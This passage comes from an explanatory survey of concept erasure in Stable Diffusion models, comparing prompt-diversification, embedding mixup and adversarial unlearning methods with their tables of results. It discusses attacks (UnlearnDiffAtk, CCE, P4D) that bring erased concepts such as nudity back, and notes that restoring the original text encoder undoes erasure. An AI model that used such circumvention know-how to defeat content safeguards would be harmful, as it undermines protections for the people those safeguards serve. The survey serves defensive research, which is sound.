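| 5 contexts | 0.35 | 86.92 |
| 10 contexts | 0.18 | 90.10 |
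| 20 contexts | 0.05 | 87.00 |
| 50 contexts | 0.05 | 87.75 |

Five contexts give nearly all of the improvement, and the differences after that are too small to mean much. Plain ESD scores 7.35 on the same actor in another of the paper's tables, instead of 8.20, so results can apparently shift by more than the gap between 5 contexts and 50. Pham and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 prompts give the best balance, although they used 20 in their main experiments. They also varied the number of prompts for Diversified-UCE, which blends embeddings instead of joining texts. Its score for Cavill was 8.90 with 5 prompts, 7.33 with 10, 6.95 with 20 and 7.50 with 50, compared with 10.25 for plain UCE.

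The curve may be flat because Level 1 prompts are so alike. Fifty prompts that share the same opening words and differ only in the action aren't much more varied than five. Fifty prompts that differed in word order, framing and scene would better test whether more variety helps.

The drop from 8.20 to 0.35 is also hard to attribute to variety alone, because the table has no row for a single contextual prompt or for the keyword paired with an anchor. If Diversified-ESD does use an anchor, part of the drop could come from replacing negative guidance.

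### Using rough prompts instead

Zhang and colleagues take almost the opposite view of prompt quality. Their method, Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), fine-tunes the model only at the later denoising steps. In the final stage of training, it also varies the prompt, a technique they call Prompt Augmentation.

A language model such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek first writes ten rules for expanding the concept into a longer text. One rule is "a picture of {}", which turns "cat" into "a picture of a cat". The program then damages the result by inserting random characters, shuffling the words, or dropping words other than the keyword. "A picture of a cat" might become "cat a of picture" or "picture xq7 of a cat". Finally, the program adds random noise to the text embedding.

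Zhang and colleagues argue that the quality of the rules doesn't need strict control because the noise will disturb the embedding anyway. They want many embeddings scattered near the target, so that the model unlearns the surrounding region as well as the keyword. Pham and colleagues check every prompt because they want each one to produce a clear example of the target. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper compares a filtered set of prompts with an unfiltered one.

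Some evidence suggests that Prompt Augmentation helps. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the share of nudity that KSCU eliminated fell from 96.5% to 92.5%. But they removed the rules, the damaged text and the embedding noise together, so we can't tell which was responsible, and the noise alone might account for the whole effect.

Simple rules may also be enough for KSCU because of its loss. Its standard version uses negative guidance, like ESD, and has no anchor concept to place in the same context as the target. By the approximation above, training therefore pushes the model away from everything in the prompt. Adding "a picture of" does little harm, but adding a description of a bridge at dawn could do more. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that replaces the target with a concept the developer chooses. In that version, a developer could use fuller scenes by adding them to both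 concepts.

In the damaged text, shuffled words or random characters can come before the keyword, so the keyword's own vectors change from one prompt to the next. The actor prompts in Diversified Prompting lack this variation. But neither shuffling nor adding random characters produces a paraphrase, because the keyword always remains and people rarely type prompts like "cat a of picture".

### Earlier prompt sets

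Developers were training on more than a keyword well before either of these methods. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) introduced Concept Ablation in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and used it to erase concepts including the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them. Then they replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts to produce pairs with the same context, such as "a cute little cat" and "a cute little Grumpy Cat".

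Each training step adds noise to one of the ordinary cat images. The model predicts the noise once from the "cat" prompt and once from the "Grumpy Cat" prompt, and the loss pulls the second prediction toward the first. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues take both predictions from the model they are editing, whereas Diversified Prompting takes the anchor's prediction from a frozen copy. They also keep training the model on ordinary cat pictures with those pictures' own prompts, because erasing "Grumpy Cat" could otherwise damage "cat", the anchor contained in the target's name.

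A second version, which pairs the "Grumpy Cat" prompt with a picture of an ordinary cat and trains on the usual noise-prediction loss, was less effective.

For styles, Kumari and colleagues retrieved prompts whose CLIP embeddings were close to that of the word "painting", then added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh". They used the retrieved prompts without these phrases as anchors. Retrieval avoids having a language model invent subjects, but the retrieved subjects may not be ones Van Gogh painted.

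Their most interesting prompt set was for memorised images, which are training pictures that the model reproduces when given a certain prompt. They first asked ChatGPT for five prompts that would produce similar content, intending to use them as anchors, but many of these still reproduced the memorised picture. So they generated more paraphrases and ranked them by how often they reproduced it. The three that did so most often joined the original prompt as targets for erasure, and the ten that did so least often became the anchors. They then generated 1,000 images from the anchors and removed any that still looked like the memorised one.

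This comes closer to training on paraphrases than anything in Diversified Prompting. It also wastes fewer candidate prompts. Diversified Prompting discards those that don't produce the target, whereas Kumari and colleagues could use them as anchors. The same procedure might work for an actor such as Henry Cavill, with descriptions that reliably produce him as targets and those that don't as anchors.

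They also found that robustness to misspelled names can depend on which weights are tuned. If they tuned only the text embedding, a slight misspelling was enough to bring the target back. The version that tuned the cross-attention layers was robust to small mistakes, even though the recipe for its training prompts didn't include any. The random characters that KSCU inserts may therefore be less useful for some methods than for others.

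Varied prompts didn't become standard after Concept Ablation was published in 2023. Pham and colleagues list MACE, a 2024 method for erasing large numbers of concepts, among methods they describe as mostly keyword-based. They say their own work is, to their knowledge, the first distributional framework for concept unlearning in text-to-image diffusion models, though at least the paired contexts were already in Concept Ablation. Their additions include the filter, the tests of prompt complexity and number, and the demonstration that varied prompts can be added to several existing methods. They don't compare their recipe with Concept Ablation, so it's unclear how much it improves on the earlier method.

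Concept Ablation's results also suggest that varied prompts may achieve only so much by themselves. Zhang and colleagues used the method to erase classes such as cats and towers, then generated images from prompts for the erased class. A classifier found the class missing from only 32.5% of those images, compared with 68.6% for ESD. The two methods have different losses, so the prompts may not be the cause, but a set of 200 contexts evidently doesn't make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the method.

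## How is variation added to the embedding instead of the words?

Pham and colleagues report that with attention-based methods such as UCE, replacing the keyword with 20 contextual variants often makes the model forget far more than the target. For these methods, they change the embedding instead of the wording. Their technique, Diversified Embedding Mixup, blends the vectors for the actor's name with a tiny amount of the vectors for related words such as "a man". KSCU, which trains only on later denoising steps, adds random noise to the embedding.

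### Why full prompts cause over-forgetting

The text encoder adds information from other tokens to each token's embedding, as Lu (2024) notes in the supplement to the MACE paper. In "a photo of Henry Cavill waving", the embedding for "waving" therefore contains information about both the action and the actor. If an edit suppresses the embedding of the full prompt, it changes the keys and values for "waving" along with those for "Cavill". The same matrix handles every prompt, so the model may also fail to show other people waving.

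Pham and colleagues argue that output-based methods avoid this because they train the model to match a noise prediction for a realistic picture, which limits how far the model can go wrong. An attention-based loss compares only keys and values, so it has no such limit.

How much context is lost should also depend on whether the anchor shares the target's context, as it does in Diversified Prompting. The paper doesn't give the anchor or any scores for the failed version, so it's unclear whether full prompts are unsuitable for UCE or were only paired with the wrong anchors.

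### Blending the name with related words

Diversified Embedding Mixup works on one token at a time. Let $C$ be a set of related words or phrases, such as "a man" and "an actor", and let $\tau(c)^i$ be the vector at position $i$ in the embedding of $c$. The method replaces the target's embedding with

$$f(\tau(c_e),C)^i=\begin{cases}\tau(c_e)^i & \text{if token } i \text{ is not part of the name}\\[4pt]\dfrac{1}{|C|}\displaystyle\sum_{c\in C}\big[\alpha\,\tau(c_e)^i+(1-\alpha)\,\tau(c)^i\big] & \text{if token } i \text{ is part of the name}\end{cases}$$

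The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the original name remains. Pham and colleagues use $\alpha=0.999$ in their main experiments, which gives the following for "a photo of Henry Cavill":

| Token | Vector after mixup |
|---|---|
| Start marker, "a", "photo", "of" | Unchanged |
| "Henry" | 99.9% "Henry", 0.1% the average related vector at this position |
| "Cavill" | 99.9% "Cavill", 0.1% the average related vector at this position |
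| End marker and padding | Unchanged |

The formula matches tokens by position, so blending "a photo of Henry Cavill" with the related phrase "a photo of a man" would mix "Henry" with "a" and "Cavill" with "man". The end marker and padding would keep any information they already contain about the actor.

Pham and colleagues say that this works better than blending the two whole embeddings, though they don't report a comparison. The difference would be small in CLIP. The vectors for "a photo of" are identical in both prompts because nothing before them differs, so the only other vectors that blending the whole embeddings would change are those after the name.

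The related words depend on the target. They include "plumber" and "character" for Mario, "a device" for a cassette player, and "a painting" and "an artwork" for Kelly McKernan's style. The last pair avoids a problem with Diversified Prompting, which needed prompts for pictures that McKernan never painted.

The blended embedding then goes into the usual attention-based loss:

$$\sum_{c_e\in E}\big\|W'f(\tau(c_e),C)-W\tau(c_a)\big\|_2^2+\sum_{c_p\in P\cup C}\big\|W'\tau(c_p)-W\tau(c_p)\big\|_2^2$$

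Unlike in UCE, the first sum uses the blended name, and the second sum, the preservation term, covers the related words as well as the developer's own list $P$. If the related words were left out, an edit that redirects a vector containing some of "a man" could also damage "a man".

### One shifted point

The name suggests that the method trains on a variety of embeddings, but the formula produces only one. Write $x$ for the vector of "Cavill" and $\bar c$ for the average of the related vectors at the same position. Then

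$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big[\alpha x+(1-\alpha)c\big]=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\bar c$$

The averaging happens before the loss is computed, so UCE still receives one vector for "Cavill", in a slightly different position. Using 50 related words instead of five would move that vector a little but still produce only one.

The description of the experiments suggests a different procedure, in which each target has five separate blends, each with its own term in the loss. Diversified-UCE, the version of UCE with mixup, uses "five prompt sets" for each target, and each set mixes the target's name with one related phrase, such as "Henry Cavill" with "a human".

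The distinction turns out to matter very little at $\alpha=0.999$. Let $y_j=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)c_j$ be the blend with related word $c_j$, let $\bar y$ be the average of the $n$ blends, and let $a$ be the anchor's vector. The average loss over the separate blends is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\|W'y_j-Wa\|_2^2=\|W'\bar y-Wa\|_2^2+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\|W'(c_j-\bar c)\|_2^2$$

The first term on the right is the loss for the single point in the printed formula. The second comes from the spread of the blends and is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^2$, which is one millionth. Five separate blends would therefore train the matrix almost exactly as one does.

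They could still matter if the program adds the five errors instead of averaging them, because erasure would then count five times as much relative to preservation. That extra weight alone could erase the target more thoroughly and do more damage to what the model has learned about other people.

### How much does the preservation term contribute?

Suppose the edit satisfies both parts of the loss exactly. It maps the blended vector to the anchor's output, so $W'(\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\bar c)=Wa$, and it leaves every related word unchanged, so $W'\bar c=W\bar c$. Solving for the unblended name gives

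$$W'x=Wa+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(Wa-W\bar c)$$

At $\alpha=0.999$ the fraction is about 0.001, so "Cavill" gets practically the same keys and values as under plain UCE. The correction is even smaller if the related words resemble the anchor. In this idealised case, Diversified-UCE is nearly the same as plain UCE with "a man" and similar phrases added to the list of concepts to keep.

The earlier three-coordinate illustration gives a similar answer. The prompt by name was $(1,0,1)$, and another actor, who shared only the class coordinate, was $(0,0,1)$. If "a man" is also $(0,0,1)$, the blended name is $(\alpha,0,1)$. Without a preservation term, the other actor shifts by $1/(1+\alpha^2)$, which is 0.500 with no blending, 0.5005 at $\alpha=0.999$ and 0.55 at $\alpha=0.9$. Blending makes the collateral forgetting slightly worse because the class makes up more of the target. Holding the shift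 of "a man" at zero removes the other actor's shift.

Real preservation terms are penalties, so the blend may have somewhat more influence than calculated here. A run with $\alpha=1$ and the related words still in the preservation term would measure that influence directly. Pham and colleagues don't report such a run, and their baseline, plain UCE, has neither change.

The benefit to other celebrities is also uncertain in the test on Henry Cavill alone. With plain UCE, the others' GPT-score, which measures resemblance from 0 to 100, was 88.97. For Diversified-UCE, one table gives 90.95 and another gives 89.05, apparently for the same run, since all the other figures match. The improvement is therefore either about two points or almost nothing. The second table also lists 20 related prompts for that run, although the paper describes the experiment as using five.

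Cavill's own score did improve in that test, from 10.25 to 6.95. This part of the gain seems more likely to come from a heavier erasure term than from protecting "a man", which wouldn't obviously make the actor harder to produce. When Pham and colleagues added mixup to RECE, another attention-based method with a closed-form solution, the scores hardly changed. Cavill's went from 8.05 to 7.78 and the others' from 77.42 to 77.87.

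### What happens with a stronger blend?

Pham and colleagues tested four values of $\alpha$ while erasing ten celebrities at once, including Henry Cavill, Margot Robbie and Elon Musk. They measured preservation on 15 other celebrities, such as Taylor Swift and Leonardo DiCaprio.

| Method | GPT-score, erased celebrities (lower is better) | GPT-score, retained celebrities (higher is better) | CLIP-i, retained celebrities (higher is better) |
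|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UCE | 4.48 | 31.42 | 62.90 |
| Mixup, α = 0.999 | 2.83 | 24.40 | 66.92 |
| Mixup, α = 0.990 | 2.79 | 23.00 | 64.60 |
| Mixup, α = 0.950 | 3.05 | 15.37 | 60.58 |
| Mixup, α = 0.900 | 2.53 | 13.10 | 60.09 |

With plain UCE, the GPT-score for other celebrities is 88.97 after erasing one person but only 31.42 after erasing ten. In the ten-person case, Mixup at $\alpha=0.999$ lowers the score further, to 24.40, even though CLIP-i shows that the pictures as a whole stay closer to the original model's. A similar pose or background can raise CLIP-i, so the GPT-score is the better guide to whether the model still draws a recognizable Taylor Swift. By GPT-score, Diversified-UCE doesn't reduce over-forgetting here, despite the paper's general claim that diversified methods improve both erasure and preservation.

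The retained celebrities fare worse at lower $\alpha$. Their score falls by nearly half as $\alpha$ drops from 0.999 to 0.900, while the score for the erased celebrities stays between 2.5 and 3.1. This is plausibly because all ten names take in a larger share of general words for people, so the edit acts more on what celebrities have in common. Pham and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the related words become more entangled with the target.

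Their account of erasure is inconsistent. In the results, they say that erasure improves marginally as $\alpha$ falls and then levels off. In the discussion, they cite the same table but say that a lower $\alpha$ weakens the unlearning signal and degrades erasure. The table doesn't support the claim in the discussion, because the lowest score for the erased celebrities, 2.53, comes at the lowest $\alpha$.

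The argument for $\alpha=0.999$ therefore depends on preservation. But the retained score rises each time $\alpha$ moves closer to 1, so the trend does not support blending at all.

### Does high dimension require such a small blend?

Pham and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for keeping $\alpha$ so close to 1. They write the blended vector as $y=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)z$, where $z$ is the added vector and $d$ is the number of coordinates. The name is the signal and the added vector is the noise, which gives

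$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}\;\propto\;\frac{\alpha^2\|x\|^2}{(1-\alpha)^2d},\qquad \cos(x,y)\approx\frac{\alpha\|x\|}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\|x\|^2+(1-\alpha)^2d}}$$

The cosine measures how closely the blended vector's direction matches that of the name's embedding, and a cosine of 1 means the directions are identical. A random vector with $d$ independent standard normal coordinates has a squared length of about $d$, so when $d$ is large, even a small share of it could outweigh the name's embedding.

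Whether this happens depends on the length of $x$, which is unspecified in the argument. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, where $d=768$, a name vector of length 1 would make the cosine fall from 0.9996 at $\alpha=0.999$ to 0.31 at $\alpha=0.9$, leaving very little of the name. But if the vector's squared length is also about $d$, the dimension cancels out, and the cosine is still 0.994 at $\alpha=0.9$. The second case is probably more accurate, because CLIP's text encoder ends with a layer that normalises each vector to a squared length of $d$ before applying a learned rescaling.

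The formula also assumes that the added vector is unrelated to the name. That is reasonable for random noise but less so for "a man", whose embedding is probably similar to a male actor's. The blend would then stay even closer to the name than the formula predicts. This fits the test results, in which the model still erased the ten celebrities just as well at $\alpha=0.9$.

### Replacing the related words with noise

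If related words supply useful information about the target, replacing them with random numbers should work less well. Pham and colleagues tested this in the same ten-celebrity setting by replacing $\tau(c)^i$ with a random vector $n$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, keeping the weight at 0.001.

| Method | GPT-score, erased celebrities (lower is better) | GPT-score, retained celebrities (higher is better) | CLIP-i, retained celebrities (higher is better) |
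|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UCE | 4.48 | 31.42 | 62.90 |
| Mixup with related words | 2.83 | 24.40 | 66.92 |
| Mixup with random noise | 2.85 | 36.95 | 69.40 |

Noise erased the targets about as well as related words did by GPT-score, and slightly less well by CLIP-i. It preserved the other celebrities much better than either alternative. Pham and colleagues had called the noise version conceptually inappropriate because a random vector isn't a concept the preservation term can protect. They say it succeeded because words like "a man" are entangled with other concepts and bring those connections into the blended embedding, whereas a random vector has none.

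That could explain a difference at $\alpha=0.9$, but here the two blended vectors differ by only about one part in a thousand. A difference that small seems unlikely to change the retained score by 12.55 points unless the least-squares problem is extremely sensitive to its inputs.

The two versions may also have differed in the preservation term, since the paper doesn't specify whether the noise version still protected the related words. If it didn't, preservation was better in the version without the term meant to improve it. The obvious next test would be to repeat both versions with several random draws and the same preservation list. The experiment gives no support to the idea that mixup works because of the related words' meaning.

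### Training on a neighbourhood

Zhang and colleagues use noise for a different purpose in KSCU. Prompt Augmentation adds Gaussian noise to scatter the training embeddings around the target, so that the model learns to suppress the concept across what they call a "continuous semantic neighborhood".

Whereas mixup moves the training point, KSCU surrounds it. A linear layer shows how this changes the training. Suppose $x$ is the target's vector, $t$ is a fixed training target, $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, and $n$ has independent standard normal coordinates. Then

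$$\mathbb{E}_n\|W'(x+\sigma n)-t\|_2^2=\|W'x-t\|_2^2+\sigma^2\|W'\|_F^2$$

Here $\|W'\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. The first term is ordinary training on the single point. The second term trains the layer's output to change less when the embedding changes in any direction, so that nearby embeddings give nearly the same output as $x$. Shifting $x$ to another point adds no such term.

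The penalty also risks weakening concepts that the developer wants to keep. In a single linear layer, it weakens the response to every prompt. KSCU trains a much larger nonlinear network, so the flattening could stay mostly local to the target, but a concept with a very similar embedding might still become somewhat less distinct.

The calculation assumes that the training target stays fixed while the embedding moves. KSCU probably works this way, since its algorithm passes both the original concept and the altered prompt to the loss. This suggests that the frozen model computes the target from the original while the edited model receives the altered version. But the printed loss contains only one prompt. If both models received the same noisy embedding, the target would move with the noise and there would be less flattening.

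The paper doesn't give the scale of the noise, which matters because very small noise produces near-copies of the original embedding, while very large noise produces embeddings that no longer evoke the target. Training on the latter could change unrelated behaviour. Pham and colleagues' earlier test on churches roughly indicates the useful range for Stable Diffusion, since recognisable churches were still common at a noise ratio of 0.3 and had nearly vanished at 1.0.

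Prompt Augmentation doesn't seem to harm general image quality. KSCU's FID on COCO captions was slightly better with it (14.1) than without it (14.5). But COCO captions rarely reveal damage to concepts closely related to the target, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding noise.

A neighbourhood can also be built from real prompts. In the supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li (2026) samples embeddings from a "continuous convex concept manifold" built from a bank of 5 to 50 prompts. "Convex" suggests that each sample is a weighted average of the prompts' embeddings. If the weights vary between samples, they give a spread of points, whereas mixup's fixed, equal weights always give the same point.

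Li found that the samples became more similar to the target's embedding as the bank grew, but that this levelled off beyond 30 prompts. Greater similarity may not mean better coverage, because averages of many prompts tend to cluster near the centre. A larger bank could therefore bring the samples closer to the target while making them less varied.

A region built from real prompts at least extends in the directions in which people reword things, which Gaussian noise rarely does. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 vectors of 768 coordinates, or 59,136 numbers, and the cosine between a random direction in that space and the direction of a given paraphrase is typically about 0.004. Gaussian noise can make the model less sensitive around the keyword, but it will almost never land near a distant paraphrase. Optimizing the noise to defeat the model can find the directions in which the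 concept comes back.

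## How does sampling varied prompts differ from training against worst-case prompts?

At every update, adversarial training uses optimisation to find a change to the prompt's embedding that makes the partly edited model produce the erased concept again, such as Henry Cavill. It then trains the model on the changed embedding. Diversified Prompting instead takes its prompts from a list written before training starts.

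### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let $\ell(\theta',x)$ be the erasure loss for one text embedding $x$, meaning the squared difference between the edited model's noise prediction and its training target. If the contextual variants have embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$, Diversified Prompting looks for weights that minimise the average

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta',x_i)$$

Adversarial training tries to minimise the largest loss in a whole set $B$ of permitted changes to the target's embedding:

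$$\max_{x\in B}\ \ell(\theta',x)$$

Either loss can include a preservation term. The variants stay fixed during training, but the worst embedding in $B$ can change whenever the weights change. Once the model has unlearned one way of asking for Cavill, the next search may find another.

The average loss over a set of prompt variants can be low even if the loss on one variant is high. An average of 0.05 over 20 variants could mean that every variant has a loss of 0.05, or that 19 have a loss of zero and one has a loss of 1. With $n$ variants, the highest loss can be up to $n$ times the average.

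For prompts that aren't on the list, the average gives no limit at all without a further assumption. If the loss could change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between embeddings, then a new prompt $y$ would satisfy

$$\ell(\theta',y)\le \ell(\theta',x_i)+K\,\|y-x_i\|$$

for every variant $x_i$. This helps only if $K$ is small or $y$ is close to one of the variants. A description of Cavill's best-known role may be far from all of them, and nobody has a useful value of $K$ for a network as large as Stable Diffusion's.

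*Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) shows that training against one prompt can leave a model vulnerable to worst-case prompts. The experiment fine-tuned a small diffusion model that draws handwritten digits to draw one of the other nine digits when asked for a 0. This protected against the trained input, but a search found other inputs that still produced a 0 with very high probability. Since the fine-tuning used only one input, the experiment doesn't test how much a varied list would have helped.

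Adversarial training has gaps too. If the largest loss in $B$ were small, every embedding in $B$ would be safe, but a search of a few dozen steps may miss the largest loss. A stronger search could then find an embedding that still produces the actor. Also, if $B$ contains only small changes to the name, it may leave out a description that doesn't use the name, even one that a developer could easily have put on a list.

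### AdvUnlearn's two loops

The best-documented adversarial method is AdvUnlearn, which Zhang and colleagues (a different team from KSCU's) built on ESD. It trains for 1,000 updates, each with an inner and an outer loop.

The inner loop keeps the model's weights fixed. It starts from a random change to the embedding and adjusts it over 30 steps to bring the edited model's prediction as close as possible to what the original model predicted for the target concept. This isn't quite the same as maximising $\ell$, because an embedding that produced meaningless noise could also have a high erasure loss without bringing the concept back.

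The outer loop then updates the weights once. If $c^*$ is the altered prompt from the inner loop and $R$ is a set of prompts to keep, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta',c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{c_p\in R}\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(c_p)\big\|_2^2$$

The first part applies ESD's negative guidance to the altered prompt. The second is a preservation term with weight $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues' retain set, $R$, contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]", with classes from an existing image dataset. Each update samples five of them at random.

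They added this term because the search alone damaged the model badly. The table shows their results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rate is for UnlearnDiffAtk, and FID comes from 10,000 everyday captions.

| Method | Part of the model trained | Attack success rate (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
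| ESD with the inner loop | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding the inner loop to ESD reduced the attack success rate by about 30 points, but adding the retain set then reversed more than two-thirds of that reduction. AdvUnlearn became much more robust only when Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net. Even then, plain ESD applied to the text encoder had a lower attack success rate than AdvUnlearn, because its general image quality had degraded so much (FID 59.10) that it could hardly generate nudity.

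AdvUnlearn's FID is close to the original model's, but its CLIP score is 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model and 0.302 for ordinary ESD. The pictures still look realistic but match their prompts less well. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also raised the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%.

The contents of the retain set matter as much as its weight. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove prompts from the set that might lead to the target, such as those that draw attention to clothing or the body. Without this filter, the preservation term can preserve some of what the erasure term is meant to remove. When the retain set used classes from COCO, filtering reduced the attack success rate from 38.03% to 21.13%. With the same number of prompts using classes from ImageNet, another image collection, the rate was 45.07%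 even after filtering.

Developers can also reuse the trained text encoder in related models. Zhang and colleagues moved their nudity-erased encoder to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training, and the attack success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper, a customised model, it fell only from 90.14% to 61.27%. But this training doesn't change the image network, so anyone who has the weights can undo the erasure by putting the original encoder back.

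### How much does the search cost, and what does it miss?

On one A6000 graphics card, each AdvUnlearn update took 78.57 seconds, or about 22 hours for the full 1,000. When Zhang and colleagues used a one-step search, each update took 12.13 seconds, or a little over three hours in total, but the attack success rate rose from 21.13% to 28.87%. The difference between the two times suggests that each search step takes about 2.3 seconds and the rest of the update about 10. Contextual variants add almost nothing to the time per update.

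The longer search gave good protection against some attacks. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 36% of the time against ESD but only 2% against AdvUnlearn. For churches, it succeeded 60% of the time against ESD and 6% against AdvUnlearn. The removal of styles and objects is also easier to protect than the removal of nudity. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for styles and objects, whereas protection for nudity kept improving as Zhang and colleagues trained more layers.

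Another attack, CCE, did much better than UnlearnDiffAtk. It works directly with embeddings instead of having to produce text, which gives it many more possibilities to search.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk success rate | CCE success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

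AdvUnlearn's inner loop also searches over embeddings, so the difference between text and embedding attacks can't fully explain the gap. The search during training evidently missed some attacks that CCE could find afterwards. The first column is more relevant to a website that accepts only text, and the second to a model whose weights are public.

### Other adversarial methods

Before AdvUnlearn, Receler (2023) applied adversarial training to small modules added to the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues call it the work most relevant to theirs. RACE followed in 2024 and, like AdvUnlearn, fine-tunes the model's own weights. RECE, also from 2024, adds an adversarial step to the kind of closed-form editing that UCE uses. STEREO, from the same year, first collects strong adversarial prompts, then uses them to erase the concept in a separate stage.

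Pham and colleagues argue that these methods often make a model forget more than it should, so the methods need extra modules or balancing terms to limit this. They see their own contextual variants as a lighter addition to an existing method.

Later attempts to bring the concept's meaning into the search include SAGE and S-GRACE, both from 2025. SAGE alters the prompt template during adversarial fine-tuning, so the search includes the words around the target as well as the target.

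### Changing what the model moves away from

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that earlier adversarial training should have varied the source of its negative guidance as well as the prompt that the edited model receives. AdvUnlearn varies the prompt, but by their account it still takes its negative guidance from the original keyword, so the model learns to move away from one word rather than from the whole concept.

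They illustrate the problem with five words: "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". To measure how the model represents each word, they use its noise prediction at the noisiest step. In the original model, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together and the other three were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for the first two moved far from the original model's, but those for the other three changed much less.

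This is good evidence against ESD with a single keyword. The criticism applies less clearly to AdvUnlearn, because the loss Zhang and colleagues print uses the altered prompt in place of the keyword throughout. Taken literally, that loss makes the negative guidance vary with the prompt.

AEGIS replaces the keyword in the negative guidance with a learned embedding $c'$, called the adversarial erasure target. The edited model's prediction for an adversarial prompt has to match

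$$\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(c')-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]$$

The training program keeps adjusting $c'$ so that the original model's prediction for $c'$ stays close to both the original model's prediction for the keyword and the edited model's current prediction for the keyword. To save time, it makes one small adjustment per update, starting from the previous $c'$.

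Li and colleagues describe $c'$ as an approximation to the "semantic center" of the concept, but the loss doesn't guarantee this because it contains no synonyms. The midpoint between two predictions minimizes the total squared distance to them, so $c'$ should end up somewhere between the keyword's original meaning and its partly erased one. It may also lie near words like "erotic", but that has to be shown by experiment.

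The learned target clearly helps, whatever the reason. In one set of tests on nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 76.05% of the time against ESD and 64.79% against AdvUnlearn. Giving ESD the learned target reduced the attack's success rate to 26.06% without any training on adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn with the learned target had the lowest rate, 5.63%. In these tests, changing what the model moved away from reduced the attack's success far more than changing the prompt the model received in training.

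### Preservation without a retain set

Li and colleagues also object to the retain set because a few hundred prompts can't represent everything that Stable Diffusion learned, and some of those prompts may teach the model the erased concept again. AEGIS replaces the retain set with a limit on how far the weights move from their original values.

Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss, and let $g_r=\theta'-\theta$, which points from the original weights to the current ones. Whenever the erasure step would carry the weights further from the original, AEGIS replaces $g_e$ with

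$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

With $\omega=1$, this removes the part of the step that leads directly away from the original model. The weights can still move to other values at about the same distance from it. With $\omega=0$, the erasure step is unchanged. $\omega$ starts at 0 so that the model can begin to unlearn, and rises when the two aims conflict.

When Li and colleagues used COCO prompts for preservation instead, the attack success rate rose only from 8.45% to 9.93%, and FID rose from 17.43 to 18.15. Doing without a retain set is therefore convenient but makes a fairly small difference to either measure. Removing the learned target raised the attack success rate much more, to 52.11%.

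Small changes to the weights can still damage the concepts most like the target, and the main comparisons use only FID and CLIP scores, which rarely reveal such damage.

### Does AEGIS beat the earlier methods?

Li and colleagues compared AEGIS with other methods under three attacks. The table shows the results for one of them, UnlearnDiffAtk. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of AdvUnlearn, because Li and colleagues trained the U-Net in every method they compared.

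| Method | Nudity: attack success | Van Gogh: attack success | Church: attack success | FID after erasing nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.24% | 36% | 60% | 18.18 |
| RECE | 72.54% | 52% | 54% | 17.61 |
| Receler | 64.79% | 36% | 50% | 17.26 |
| AdvUnlearn, U-Net | 64.79% | 38% | 58% | 19.34 |
| STEREO | 14.08% | 30% | 28% | 18.27 |
| AEGIS | 8.45% | 12% | 6% | 17.43 |
| AdvUnlearn, text encoder | 21.13% | 2% | 6% | 19.34 |

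AEGIS has the lowest attack success rate among the methods that train the U-Net. But Zhang and colleagues had already found that AdvUnlearn works less well when it trains the U-Net. Compared with the version of AdvUnlearn they prefer, AEGIS does better on nudity, equally well on churches and worse on Van Gogh. The comparison is imperfect because the results come from separate papers, but it makes AEGIS's advantage look much smaller than Li and colleagues suggest.

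The FID for AdvUnlearn also looks wrong. Li and colleagues report 19.34 for the U-Net version, but Zhang and colleagues reported 19.88 for that version and 19.34 for the text-encoder version. The row seems to combine the U-Net version's robustness with the text-encoder version's image quality.

The ranking is similar for the other attacks. P4D's success rate for nudity was 12.06% against AEGIS, 45.77% against STEREO and 65.49% against Receler. STEREO resists UnlearnDiffAtk much better than it resists P4D.

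AEGIS was less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a newer model, where UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity rose to 26.76% even though the model's makers had filtered its training images. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's different text encoder and training data leave concepts more entangled. AEGIS still did better on this model than the seven other methods they tested, including AdvUnlearn, against which the attack succeeded 58.45% of the time.

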